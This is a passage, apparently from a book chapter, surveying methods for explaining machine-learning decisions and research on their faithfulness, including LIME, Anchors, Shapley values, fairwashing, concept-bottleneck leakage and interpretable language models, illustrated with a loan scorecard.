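Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models because the words that such models use are known. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, with each model using at most ten words per review. They measured what share of those words appeared in LIME's explanations. LIME found more than 90 percent of them for both kinds of model on both datasets.

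Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a greedy method that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. They found that it did substantially worse on trees than on logistic regression because changing one word often had no effect on a tree's prediction, just as changing one input had no effect on the prediction for Applicant 2.

The 90 percent figure was good evidence in 2016 that LIME could find the inputs a small model uses, but it doesn't show that LIME's weights are right. If the words counted as used by a tree were those on its path, as seems likely, some could come from redundant conditions, and finding them would count as a success.

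Later work has been more critical. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient, and the problem is worse near a decision boundary or where data are sparse. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) warns that a linear surrogate may miss a hierarchical boundary, such as a decision tree's. An ordinary tree may not be a better surrogate, because the usual training methods can produce unstable trees. Ribeiro and colleagues had already acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing users the result.

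### Anchors

Anchors, which the same three researchers published in 2018, reports a rule instead of weights. It uses samples to look for a short list of conditions that the case meets and that nearly always lead to the same output. If all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, "clean record" leads to approval only 75 percent of the time, so Anchors might add low card use, which raises the figure to 100 percent. But if 96 percent of sampled applicants with a clean record got the loan, "clean record" alone could pass a 95 percent threshold, and Applicant 1 would be an exception to that rule.

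Marques-Silva reports how often such exceptions exist for boosted trees, models that combine many small trees. A logic-based program searched for any possible input that fitted the rule but got a different output. It found exceptions to between 80.5 and 99.7 percent of the rules on four datasets, and to 3 percent on the fifth, which concerned loans.

This test is stricter than the Anchors criterion, which only requires exceptions to be rare among sampled cases. It also counts inputs that may never occur in practice, and Marques-Silva notes that the results are less negative when known constraints on the inputs rule some of these out. The figures show that an Anchors rule shouldn't be treated as a guarantee, but they don't show that the rules usually mislead people.

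Siala and colleagues found a way to expose errors by comparing the rules with each other. If two rules predict different outputs and some possible case satisfies both, at least one of them is wrong about that case. They generated rules for four kinds of model on each of three datasets, on income, reoffending and loans.

All twelve combinations produced contradictory rules. The share of pairs of opposing rules that could both apply ranged from 0.25 percent, for a random forest on the reoffending data, to 9.38 percent, for logistic regression on the loan data. Logistic regression had the highest share on every dataset, although it was the most readable of the four models. Siala and colleagues suggest that more accurate models tend to get more consistent rules. This doesn't fit the loan data well, where the neural network had both the lowest test accuracy and the lowest share of contradictions.

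### Shapley values

Shapley values divide an output among the inputs. We met them as a way to share power among the members of a committee, and the SHAP tool applies the same idea to predictions. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the others vary. The value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

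We reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the average output, and average each input's changes over all possible orders.

We again assume that the sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, and we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. Before we know anything about Applicant 2, the average output is 7/16. Revealing the clean record first raises it to 12/16. Revealing low card use next raises it to 1, and the other two inputs add nothing. Averaged over all 24 possible orders, the increase from revealing each input is 0.224 for the record, 0.141 each for card use and history, and 0.057 for the job. These add up to 9/16, the difference between 7/16 and 1. Unlike one-at-a-time testing, this method assigns part of the increase to each of the four conditions.

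If we use the score instead of the decision, the calculation is much simpler. Each Shapley value is then the applicant's points for a factor minus the average points for that factor, as with the baselines for reason codes.

### A positive value for an irrelevant input

Marques-Silva argues that Shapley values can mislead even when someone calculates them exactly. His example is a model with four yes-or-no inputs, written here as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It gives the output 1 for these six combinations and 0 for the other ten:

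| Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Take the case (0, 0, 1, 1), which gets a 0. No row in the table has 0 for both input 1 and input 2, so these two values guarantee the output. No row has 0 for input 2 and 1 for input 4 either, so those values also guarantee it. The sufficient reasons are therefore inputs 1 and 2, and inputs 2 and 4. The flip sets are input 2 alone, and inputs 1 and 4 together. Input 3 appears in none of these. The Shapley values are:

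| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a sufficient reason? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Shapley value | −0.125 | −0.333 | 0.083 | 0 |

Input 3 gets a positive value although it is irrelevant to the decision, while input 4 is relevant and gets 0. In another of Marques-Silva's examples, the irrelevant input gets the largest value. The model outputs 1 if input 4 is true and exactly two of the other three inputs are true, and 0 otherwise. When all four are true, inputs 1, 2 and 3 are enough to make the output 0, so input 4 is irrelevant. Yet input 4 gets a value of 0.17, while the others get −0.12 each.

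*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one in models with any number of yes-or-no inputs, but leaves open how common this is. A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), reports the same problem in initial experiments on publicly available classifiers.

The same thing happens with the loan scorecard. Applicant 4 scores 30 points, with low card use, a missed payment, a short history and no steady job. The sufficient reasons for the refusal are the missed payment with the short history, and the missed payment with the lack of a steady job. Low card use can't help guarantee a refusal, but its Shapley value is 0.109, larger in size than the values for history (−0.099) and the job (−0.057).

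Applicant 4's values are less misleading if we look at the signs. Low card use has a positive value because it counted in the applicant's favour, and the three unmet conditions have negative values. But signs don't always separate the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones. For Applicant 1, the missing job has a small negative value, −0.016, although it played no part in the refusal.

### Average effects and reasons

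Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the values measure an input's average effect, not whether it belongs to a sufficient reason. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, show that for yes-or-no outputs, $v(S)$ measures how close the inputs in $S$ come to being sufficient for the output. An input's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to $v(S)$ over many sets of other inputs. An input with a nonzero average effect need not belong to a sufficient reason.

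This reply explains both odd values in the truth table. Revealing that input 3 is 1 raises the average output from 3/8 to 1/2, so input 3's value is positive. Revealing input 4 raises the average output if we have already revealed input 1, and lowers it by the same amount if we have already revealed input 2. These effects cancel, so input 4's value is 0.

The reply successfully defends the arithmetic. But a value of 0 is commonly understood to mean no contribution, a reading that *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces to earlier work, and input 4 shows that this is wrong. Watson and colleagues also quote a complaint that there is no standard way to turn Shapley values into a statement about how a model behaves, so developers rely on their own ideas of what the numbers mean. A Shapley value is a faithful report of an average effect, but a lender who presents it as a reason for the decision may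 be wrong.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives perhaps the clearest example, a tree with two yes-or-no inputs. The output is 1 if input 1 is true. Otherwise, it is 1.5 if input 2 is true and −0.5 if input 2 is false. When both inputs are true, input 1 alone determines the output. But input 1's Shapley value is 0, while input 2, which the tree never checks in this case, gets 0.25.

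Létoffé and colleagues blame the use of an average output for $v(S)$, not Shapley's formula, and propose basing $v(S)$ on sufficient reasons instead. In a simple version, $v(S)$ is 1 if the inputs in $S$ guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. The values for the truth table are then 2/3 for input 2, 1/6 each for inputs 1 and 4, and 0 for input 3. An input gets 0 exactly when it belongs to no sufficient reason. Computing these values requires finding which sets of inputs guarantee the output, which can be hard for a large model.

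### Which values should replace the originals?

To "remove" an input, one has to put another value in its place. The choice of that value can change the explanation completely. These are Applicant 1's Shapley values for the loan decision with four different replacements:

| Replacement values | Record | Card use | History | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen kinds of applicant, equally weighted | 0.193 | −0.307 | −0.307 | −0.016 |
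| Applicant 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Someone with only a clean record and a long history | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Someone with only a clean record and low card use | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing Applicant 1 with Applicant 2 gives the explanation that best matches the only sufficient reason, which is the combination of high card use and a short history. The explanations in the last two rows each contain only one factor.

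Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that a letter explaining a refusal should compare the applicant with someone close to the cutoff, because that is the standard the applicant failed to meet. This is sensible in general, but it can give a poor result here. Two kinds of approved applicant have exactly 60 points. One kind has only a clean record and a long history, and so differs from Applicant 1 only in history. A letter based on that comparison would attribute the refusal entirely to history, and Applicant 1 would not learn that lower card use would also have been enough.

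Replacing inputs separately can also create impossible cases. For example, we might replace a 60-year-old loan applicant's age with 20 but keep their 30-year credit history. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that a black box has to extrapolate to combinations on which it had little or no training data. A scorecard doesn't have to extrapolate, because its points are defined for every combination, but real applicants may have no interest in its decision about an impossible one.

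A method can avoid impossible cases by varying the other inputs only as they vary among people who share the known values. Researchers call the results conditional Shapley values. Interventional Shapley values instead come from setting inputs to new values regardless of the others. The two agree if the inputs are independent.

If the inputs are correlated, a conditional value can give credit to an input that the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows this with a model that takes two inputs and returns the first. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a clean record and nobody else. Half of all applicants have a clean record, and 90 percent of them have a steady job, compared with 10 percent of the other applicants. For an approved applicant with a steady job, the interventional values are 0.5 for the record and 0 for the job. The conditional values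 are 0.3 and 0.2. The job gets two-fifths of the credit because it helps predict the record, even though the lender's rule doesn't use it.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the dispute over whether to use interventional or conditional values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values in almost all cases, because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because the interventional method tests the model on cases that never occur and can give implausibly large values to highly correlated inputs.

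*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the goal. Loan applicants want to know why the model made its prediction, and interventional values were a better guide to changing that prediction. For scientific discovery, such as finding which genes matter, conditional values recovered more of the true inputs when the model used only a few of them. Interventional values did better when the model spread its weight across correlated inputs than when it was sparse.

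Interventional values seem clearly preferable to conditional values for faithfully explaining a written model. The explanation "You got the loan partly because of your steady job" fails the computation test if the rule doesn't use the job. The same problem would arise in the dispute over COMPAS, where conditional values could attribute part of the score to race even if the score used only age and criminal history.

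### What a person can change

An applicant can't always change the inputs that are reasons for a decision. Applicant 1's short history is part of the reason for the refusal, but it will lengthen only with time. Applicant 1 may be able to find a steady job, but that wouldn't lead to approval. Of the four inputs, only card use is both a reason for the refusal and something Applicant 1 can improve soon.

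Researchers call the ability to obtain a better decision by changing one's inputs *recourse*. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) measures it for each input separately. Let $R_j(x)$ be the cases that person $x$ could reach by changing only input $j$. The score is the share of these cases that get the decision the person wants:

$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{\big|\{x' \in R_j(x) : f(x') = \text{approve}\}\big|}{|R_j(x)|}.$$

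For Applicant 1, card use scores 1 and the job scores 0. History has no score if we consider only the next few months, because there is no change to test.

A score of 0 for every input means that either nothing the person can do will change the decision or several inputs have to change together. Applicant 4 can't undo the missed payment. A long history would bring the total to 50 and a steady job would bring it to 40, so both score 0. Together they would bring it to exactly 60. Like one-at-a-time testing, the score misses this combination, but *Feature Responsiveness Scores* treats the zeros as a warning, not as proof that nothing matters.

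The proposal is to tell people only about inputs that could lead to approval on their own. Applicant 1 would get a useful letter but an incomplete explanation, since it would leave out the short history. The proposal could also conflict with US rules, which don't let lenders omit a principal reason just because the applicant can't change it. If a lender refused people because of their age, advice about card use could help some of them get a loan while hiding the discrimination that the rules are meant to expose.

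### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Researchers have also tried to measure faithfulness directly to choose the best explanation. Shanklin and colleagues show that widely used measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Of the eight measures they compare, some test whether an explanation's numbers predict how the output changes, others test whether changing the inputs it names changes the output, and the rest test whether those inputs are enough to preserve the output.

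A small rule set shows how this happens. Suppose a different lender approves anyone with a clean record and low card use, and also anyone with a long history and a steady job. Applicant 2 satisfies both rules. Consider two explanations for the approval:

| Named inputs | Keep only these | Remove only these |
|---|---|---|
| Clean record, low card use | approve | approve |
| Clean record, long history | refuse | refuse |

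The explanation in the top row is a sufficient reason. It scores higher on sufficiency because its inputs are enough for approval on their own. The explanation in the bottom row is a flip set, and it scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing a clean record and a long history leaves neither rule satisfied. Both explanations are correct, and the two measures rank them differently because they test different properties.

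Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness is incomplete. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of inputs doesn't specify whether those inputs were enough for the decision or whether the decision depended on them. We avoided this problem by testing separately whether the inputs guaranteed the decision and whether changing them changed it. None of the eight measures replaces the computation test, since they use only the model's outputs.

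The choice of measure can affect what a lender tells people. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing reasons for refusals by their Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues describe a hypothetical applicant whose short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the risk, measured on a logarithmic scale, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley's formula divides the 4 equally, giving history and card use 2 each, so a letter with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the card use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the figure for card use were an error, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

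Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor would seem to have an effect. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement rule.

### Checking every claim against the model

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct check in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. They study systems in which a language model uses tools such as SHAP to explain another model in plain words. Their method, FAX, splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by running the explained model on altered inputs. It removes or rewrites claims that fail and doesn't present inconclusive ones as facts.

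The researchers tested FAX on 41 questions about programs trained to play Crafter, a survival game. They scored each explanation by having a language model use it to predict what the program would do in altered situations, then running the program to check the predictions. FAX scored 0.46, and the best other method scored 0.20. When the language model reflected on its draft without testing the claims, the score was 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests rather than from rewriting.

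Results on tabular data were less clear. On three familiar datasets, where guessing would score 0.5, a language model without explanation tools scored 0.74, slightly better than FAX at 0.70. It could predict much of the models' behaviour from general knowledge about diabetes, credit and reoffending. Kim and colleagues then retrained each model without its most important input. FAX scored 0.71, while the language model alone fell to 0.68 or 0.60 (the paper gives both figures). An explanation of a readable model could likewise seem faithful because it matches what people already believe about borrowers.

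FAX could also repeat the mistake of one-at-a-time testing. Kim and colleagues count a claim as refuted if, for example, removing a supposedly critical input leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose a draft explanation says Applicant 2 was approved partly because of a clean record. Without the record, the applicant still has 60 points and is approved, so this test would reject the claim, even though the record belongs to two of the three sufficient reasons. FAX allows up to three tests per claim and can change several inputs at once, so it might avoid the error if it tested the right combination. For the loan scorecard, we can check the claim against all sixteen kinds of applicant instead of choosing which combinations to test.

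## What if the rules describe a neural network or take their inputs from one?

The rules discussed so far make the decision themselves and take plain facts, such as a missed payment, as inputs. In many systems that come with a scorecard or a rule list, either something else makes the decision or the inputs are not plain facts.

Suppose a neural network makes our lender's loan decisions, and the lender fits the scorecard to those decisions and sends applicants their points. The scorecard is then a surrogate, and "40 points, 20 short of the cutoff" fails the computation test because the network never added up those points. Now suppose the scorecard makes the decisions, but a network reads each applicant's bank statements and supplies one of its inputs, a number between 0 and 1 for "steady job". The sum of the points is then exactly right, but that number may reflect more than whether the applicant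 has a steady job.

### A scorecard for school buses

Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, fit scorecards to a network that sorts photos into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Each scorecard covers one class, such as "school bus". The method has four steps:

1. Divide the photo into a grid of 56 by 56 small squares, and take the network's internal description of each square.
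2. Sort the squares into twenty groups by similarity, using the same groups for every photo. Ten of the groups collect irrelevant regions and play no further part.
3. Train a second, simpler network to imitate the classifier's yes-or-no decisions from a map of the other ten groups, adjusting the groups along the way. A penalty discourages large or scattered regions.
4. Freeze the groups and replace the second network with a scorecard.

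Let $a_k$ be the share of the photo that group $k$ covers, $m_k$ the threshold for that group and $p_k$ its points. The scorecard accepts the photo if the total reaches $T$:

$$\sum_k p_k\, \mathbb{1}[a_k > m_k] \ge T .$$

One school-bus scorecard has six groups and requires 5 points. The researchers looked at the groups and named them roof signs and lights, rows of windows, yellow panels, wheels, dark glass, and the road beneath the bus. A photo of a bus scores 14 points. An ambulance scores 2 for its wheels, so the scorecard rejects it, as the classifier does.

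Over twenty randomly chosen classes, the scorecards had an average fidelity of 98.4 percent, and the second network had 98.9 percent. These figures give equal weight to the photos the classifier accepts and the photos it rejects, so a scorecard that accepted everything would get 50 percent.

### What a high average can hide

Most of the rejected photos in this test were easy to reject because they showed something unrelated to the class. Tredowicz and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with photos from the five classes that the classifier treats as most similar. The second network's fidelity fell to 67 percent for beagles and 85 percent for school buses. The scorecards were less faithful, at 58 and 81 percent. The beagle scorecard rejected only 16 percent of the similar photos, mostly of other dogs, that the classifier rejected. The classifier also rejected a photo of a fire engine that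 earned 8 points on a school-bus scorecard for its windows, dark glass and wheels.

Even the easy test can make a surrogate look better than it would be in use. Tredowicz and colleagues estimate that if the classifier labeled only one photo in a thousand as a beagle, it would agree with just 9 percent of the second network's beagle labels. There are so many other photos that even a small error rate on them produces more false beagle labels than correct ones.

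The scorecards also did badly on the change test. When the researchers deleted one of the counted groups from a beagle photo, the classifier's decision changed 8.1 percent of the time, but the scorecard matched only 2.4 percent of those changes. For school buses, it matched 10.1 percent. Pasting a piece of a bus into another photo changed the scorecard's decision in 14.1 percent of cases and the classifier's in 0.2 percent.

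AtomEx gave a more worrying result when applied to four networks that look for heart defects in ultrasound videos of newborns. In most of the resulting models, coloured areas that show blood flow counted as evidence of a defect. Removing the colour affected all four networks, but for the two based on a model called EchoFM, it pushed the decisions in the opposite direction from what the groups implied. A doctor who relied on the scorecard for either of those two would be right that colour affects the decision but wrong about the direction.

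Tredowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not show that we recover the teacher's causal mechanism" (the teacher is the classifier). People who study the scorecard may still assume it shows the classifier's reasoning. In a user study, participants who had learned from the scorecards correctly predicted the classifier's answers for new photos 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On photos where the scorecard and the classifier disagreed, they were right only 30 percent of the time, because they followed the scorecard.

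A rule with high fidelity can still give the wrong reasons for a network's decisions when the inputs are correlated. Suppose the lender's network approves everyone with a clean payment record and nobody else. If 98 percent of applicants with a clean record have a steady job, and 98 percent of the others don't, the rule "approve anyone with a steady job" has a fidelity of 98 percent. But it gives the wrong reason for every decision, so an applicant who was refused for a missed payment and then finds a steady job, as the rule suggests, will be refused again.

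Several different surrogates can also fit about equally well. With the same image groups and six conditions each, AtomEx and a conventional points system both reached 98.4 percent fidelity over the twenty classes, and a decision tree reached 97.6 percent. Although the tree had slightly lower fidelity on this ordinary test, it did best on the similar classes, probably because it can check that a group is absent.

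### Picking the surrogate that looks fair

If many surrogates have similar fidelity, a dishonest company can choose the one that makes it look best. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to do this with rule lists. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values, and they measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

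Their program, LaundryML, adapts the CORELS algorithm for finding optimal rule lists. It searches for lists that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot \text{disagreement} + \beta \cdot \text{unfairness} + \lambda K ,$$

where disagreement is the share of cases in which the list and the black box differ, and $K$ is the number of rules. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on looking fair. After finding the best list, the program removes a condition from the search and looks again, which produces a whole collection of lists. The company can then pick whichever one it wants to show an auditor. In a second version, the program builds a list from cases similar to a single person's, to justify that person's decision.

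Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on US census data, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000, and on data about reoffending in Florida. They found rule lists that closely imitated the unfair black boxes but were considerably less unfair.

Suppose, for example, that 800 men and 200 women apply for loans, and the lender's black box approves 60 percent of the men but only 40 percent of the women. A surrogate that approves 40 of the refused women and copies every other decision approves 60 percent of both groups. It looks fair, and its fidelity is 96 percent. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the less fidelity the lender has to give up. Both models refuse the other 80 women, and the surrogate's rules can attribute each refusal to a respectable reason, such as high card use, even if the black box would have approved a man with the same record.

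In this example, the surrogate matches the black box for all the men but only 80 percent of the women. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes such differences in fidelity between groups as a possible warning sign, but notes that an imperfect surrogate made in good faith will show some difference too. No known method rules out fairwashing in general.

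A follow-up study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), suggests that detection is even harder. It found that a surrogate selected to look fair on one set of people could also justify later unfair decisions about others. The same surrogate could even justify the decisions of a different black box whose predictions were not used to build it. Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring the risk by the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, a fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the black box is fair.

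These experiments strongly support Rudin's view that added explanations shouldn't replace readable models. A reader who sees only a surrogate's rule list and its fidelity can't tell whether the surrogate is misleading, though the experiments don't show that most surrogates are.

### Shortening an equation that is already readable

A surrogate can also stand in for a readable model. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with an equation that multiplies the inputs together after raising each one to a power:

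$$z(x) = \alpha \prod_{j=1}^{m} x_j^{\beta_j} .$$

The equation hides nothing, but the version for predicting loan defaults has 42 inputs. The researchers shortened it in four ways:

- The *pruned equation* keeps only the inputs with the largest powers.
- The *directional rule* also replaces each remaining power with 1 or −1, so it keeps the direction of each effect and drops its strength.
- The *scorecard* starts from the pruned equation and turns each input into a yes-or-no condition, such as "above the median", worth 1 to 5 points.
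- The *tally* counts how many of those conditions hold.

For one version of the loan equation, the scorecard gives 5 points each for high total interest received and low total payments, 2 each for a long time since the last payment and a low last payment, and 1 each for three other conditions. It flags a loan at 11 of 17 points. The tally flags a loan if at least six of the seven conditions hold. (Several of these facts only exist once a loan is running, so neither rule could decide new applications.)

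A loan that meets the two 5-point conditions and one 2-point condition has 12 points, so the scorecard flags it. The tally counts three conditions, so it doesn't flag the loan. Someone who used the tally to explain the scorecard's decision would get both the decision and the reasons for it wrong.

The researchers measured how well each version predicted defaults and how closely its ranking of the loans matched that of the full equation:

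| Version | Predictive performance | Match with the full equation's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Pruned equation | 0.885 | 0.846 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.568 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.206 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.196 |

Predictive performance is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model and about 0.1 for guessing on this dataset. The match is a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Pruning barely reduced predictive performance, but it already changed the ranking. The largest loss came from turning amounts into yes-or-no conditions.

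A rule can predict outcomes as well as an equation does without closely matching the equation's rankings. On another dataset, about credit-card customers, the short directional rule predicted defaults as well as the full equation (0.381 against 0.380), but the match between their rankings was only 0.744. The rule could replace the equation in that case, but it explains the equation poorly. A lender who prefers the rule can use it to make the decisions, and it then describes how those decisions are computed.

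A lender can sometimes estimate the mismatch in advance. The logarithm of the full equation's score is a constant plus the sum of $\beta_j \log x_j$ over all inputs. The directional rule uses the same sum but replaces each power $\beta_j$ with 1, −1 or, for dropped inputs, 0. If $\rho$ is the correlation between these two sums in the training data, $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$ predicts how closely the rankings match. On three of the four datasets, the prediction was off by 0.017 on average. It failed on the fourth, where many cases had tied scores.

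The scorecard results are weaker evidence against scorecards than they seem, because Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed most cutpoints at the median to isolate the effect of each simplification. A scorecard learned directly from the data, as SLIM does, would probably predict better. But lenders who shorten an existing model by hand may well lose this much predictive performance without measuring the loss. The 36 survey participants found all the shortened rules easier to understand than the pruned equation, but they saw no figures on how much the shortening had reduced predictive performance.

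### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, a network turns an input, usually an image, into scores for named concepts. A simple rule then makes the prediction from those scores alone. For birds, the concepts might be "black wings" and "white belly", and the rule might add up a weight for each one.

Anyone can follow the final rule exactly and check what happens if a concept's value changes. The concept scores are the weak point, because a score of 0.91 for "steady job" can carry more information than a yes or no, and the final rule can use that extra information. Researchers call this *leakage*.

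In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then used those two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. The true answer for both concepts was always no, so the concepts should have been useless and the accuracy 50 percent, but the accuracy was 69 percent.

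The scores were useful because they reflect how closely an image resembles a 4 or a 5. Some digits look more like a 4 than others do, so the score helps identify the digit. An explanation such as "odd, because of its score for 4" would report the calculation correctly, but readers would take it to be about 4s, even though there were none.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this idea into a formula. Let $c$ be the yes-or-no concepts, $\hat c$ their scores and $y$ the label. Leakage is

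$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the label. For the digits, $c$ says nothing about whether a digit is odd, so everything the final network learned from the scores is leakage. Accurate concepts don't rule it out, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. A network can be right about every black wing and still pass on other information through the exact score.

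Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a more extreme case using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. Park shuffled the concept labels among the photos so that they meant nothing. A "label-free" bottleneck, which gets its concept scores from another AI model instead of from human labels, still classified 65.3 percent of the photos correctly, compared with 64.8 percent with the proper concepts. A model that passed on only yes-or-no concepts got 1.0 percent with the shuffled labels, the same as guessing.

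To run this test, Park had to switch off a filter that would have removed all the meaningless concepts. The result shows how much information the scores can contain, not that anyone would release a model with nonsense labels. A second test used the proper concepts and corrected some of their values, which should improve accuracy if the final rule uses each concept for what its name means. On a similar collection with ten classes, setting 50 of the 143 concepts to their correct values raised the yes-or-no model's accuracy from 86.8 to 89.3 percent but lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 86.7 to 77.8 percent.

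### Attempts to stop leakage

In the digit experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues had already trained the concept network separately so that it couldn't learn to encode hints about the final label.

Another remedy is to add unlabelled slots for information that the named concepts lack. The researchers tested this on artificial data in which the label was yes if at least two of three independent conditions held. A model with named concepts for only two of the conditions should have reached an AUC of 0.875 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing). It reached 0.999 because its scores for those two concepts also carried information about the third condition. Adding a slot for the third condition didn't reliably separate it from the other two. Removing correlations between concepts also failed, because uncorrelated scores can still carry information about each other.

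Passing on only yes-or-no concepts works better, but it often lowers accuracy. When Park trained models on the properly labelled photos in 100 classes, the yes-or-no model was 62.0 percent accurate and the label-free model 64.8 percent. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that many yes-or-no concepts together can carry more information than their names suggest.

Park recovers the lost accuracy by learning which concepts tend to occur together, such as the features of all-black birds. This model reached 65.5 percent accuracy and showed no leakage in the shuffling test, but its corrections are harder to interpret. If a user corrects "black crown", the model also revises "black throat", so the change in the prediction no longer depends only on the weight of "black crown".

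*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales must either get that information some other way or make more mistakes. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training models to predict well when all their concepts have been corrected. It adds that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if important concepts are missing.

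This is a good argument for using such models, but it doesn't make their explanations faithful. If the score for "four legs" also carries information about scales, "because it has four legs" is an incomplete reason, however well the model works. A faithful explanation would have to include the fact that part of the score reflects information its label doesn't describe.

### Language models with named concepts

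*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to build similar structures into language models. It counts a method as intrinsic if its readable components lie on the path to the output, so that modifying them changes the output. Many designs also have a side channel for information that no named concept covers, which makes the model more capable but leaves part of each prediction unexplained.

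The company Guide Labs proposes a stricter standard. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts how much the output will change if someone changes those variables.
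- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for changes of this kind.
- **Interpretation:** the human description of each variable is accurate.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

Nativeness resembles our computation test and agreement our change test. To check agreement, one first predicts the change $\hat\Delta \ell_y$ in the model's score for an output word $y$, and then makes the change and measures the actual effect $\Delta \ell_y$. The two must differ by no more than a tolerance $\xi$:

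$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat\Delta \ell_y| \le \xi .$$

Guide Labs built a model called Steerling-8B along these lines. It adds up contributions $\phi_c(y)$ from named concepts and a remainder $\rho(y)$ to score each possible word:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y).$$

The score is a plain sum, so removing a concept's contribution changes it by exactly that amount. Each concept's stated contribution therefore matches its effect on the score by design, as the points on a scorecard do.

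Leakage violates the interpretation condition. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation can perfectly predict the effect of changing this concept and still mislead anyone who reads its label.

They mainly measured whether these constraints make models weaker and whether the concepts become clearer as models grow. They trained two types of language model, with and without named concepts, across a roughly thousandfold range of computation. Models with the concepts performed slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately, separated named from unnamed information more cleanly, relied less on the unnamed information, and had concepts that matched their labels more closely. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average of similar-sized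 models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

These trends are encouraging for the interpretation and coverage conditions, but a closer match on average doesn't show that any particular label is complete. The input-word explanations come from removing one word at a time, so they have the same weakness as other one-at-a-time tests.

Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the entire model. The sum covers only the step from concepts to words, and a large neural network still computes the concepts from the text. The explanation "The model chose this word partly because of the concept 'sports'" can be exactly right about that last step without explaining why the network detected sports in the text.

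## Does the deployed system do what the written model says?

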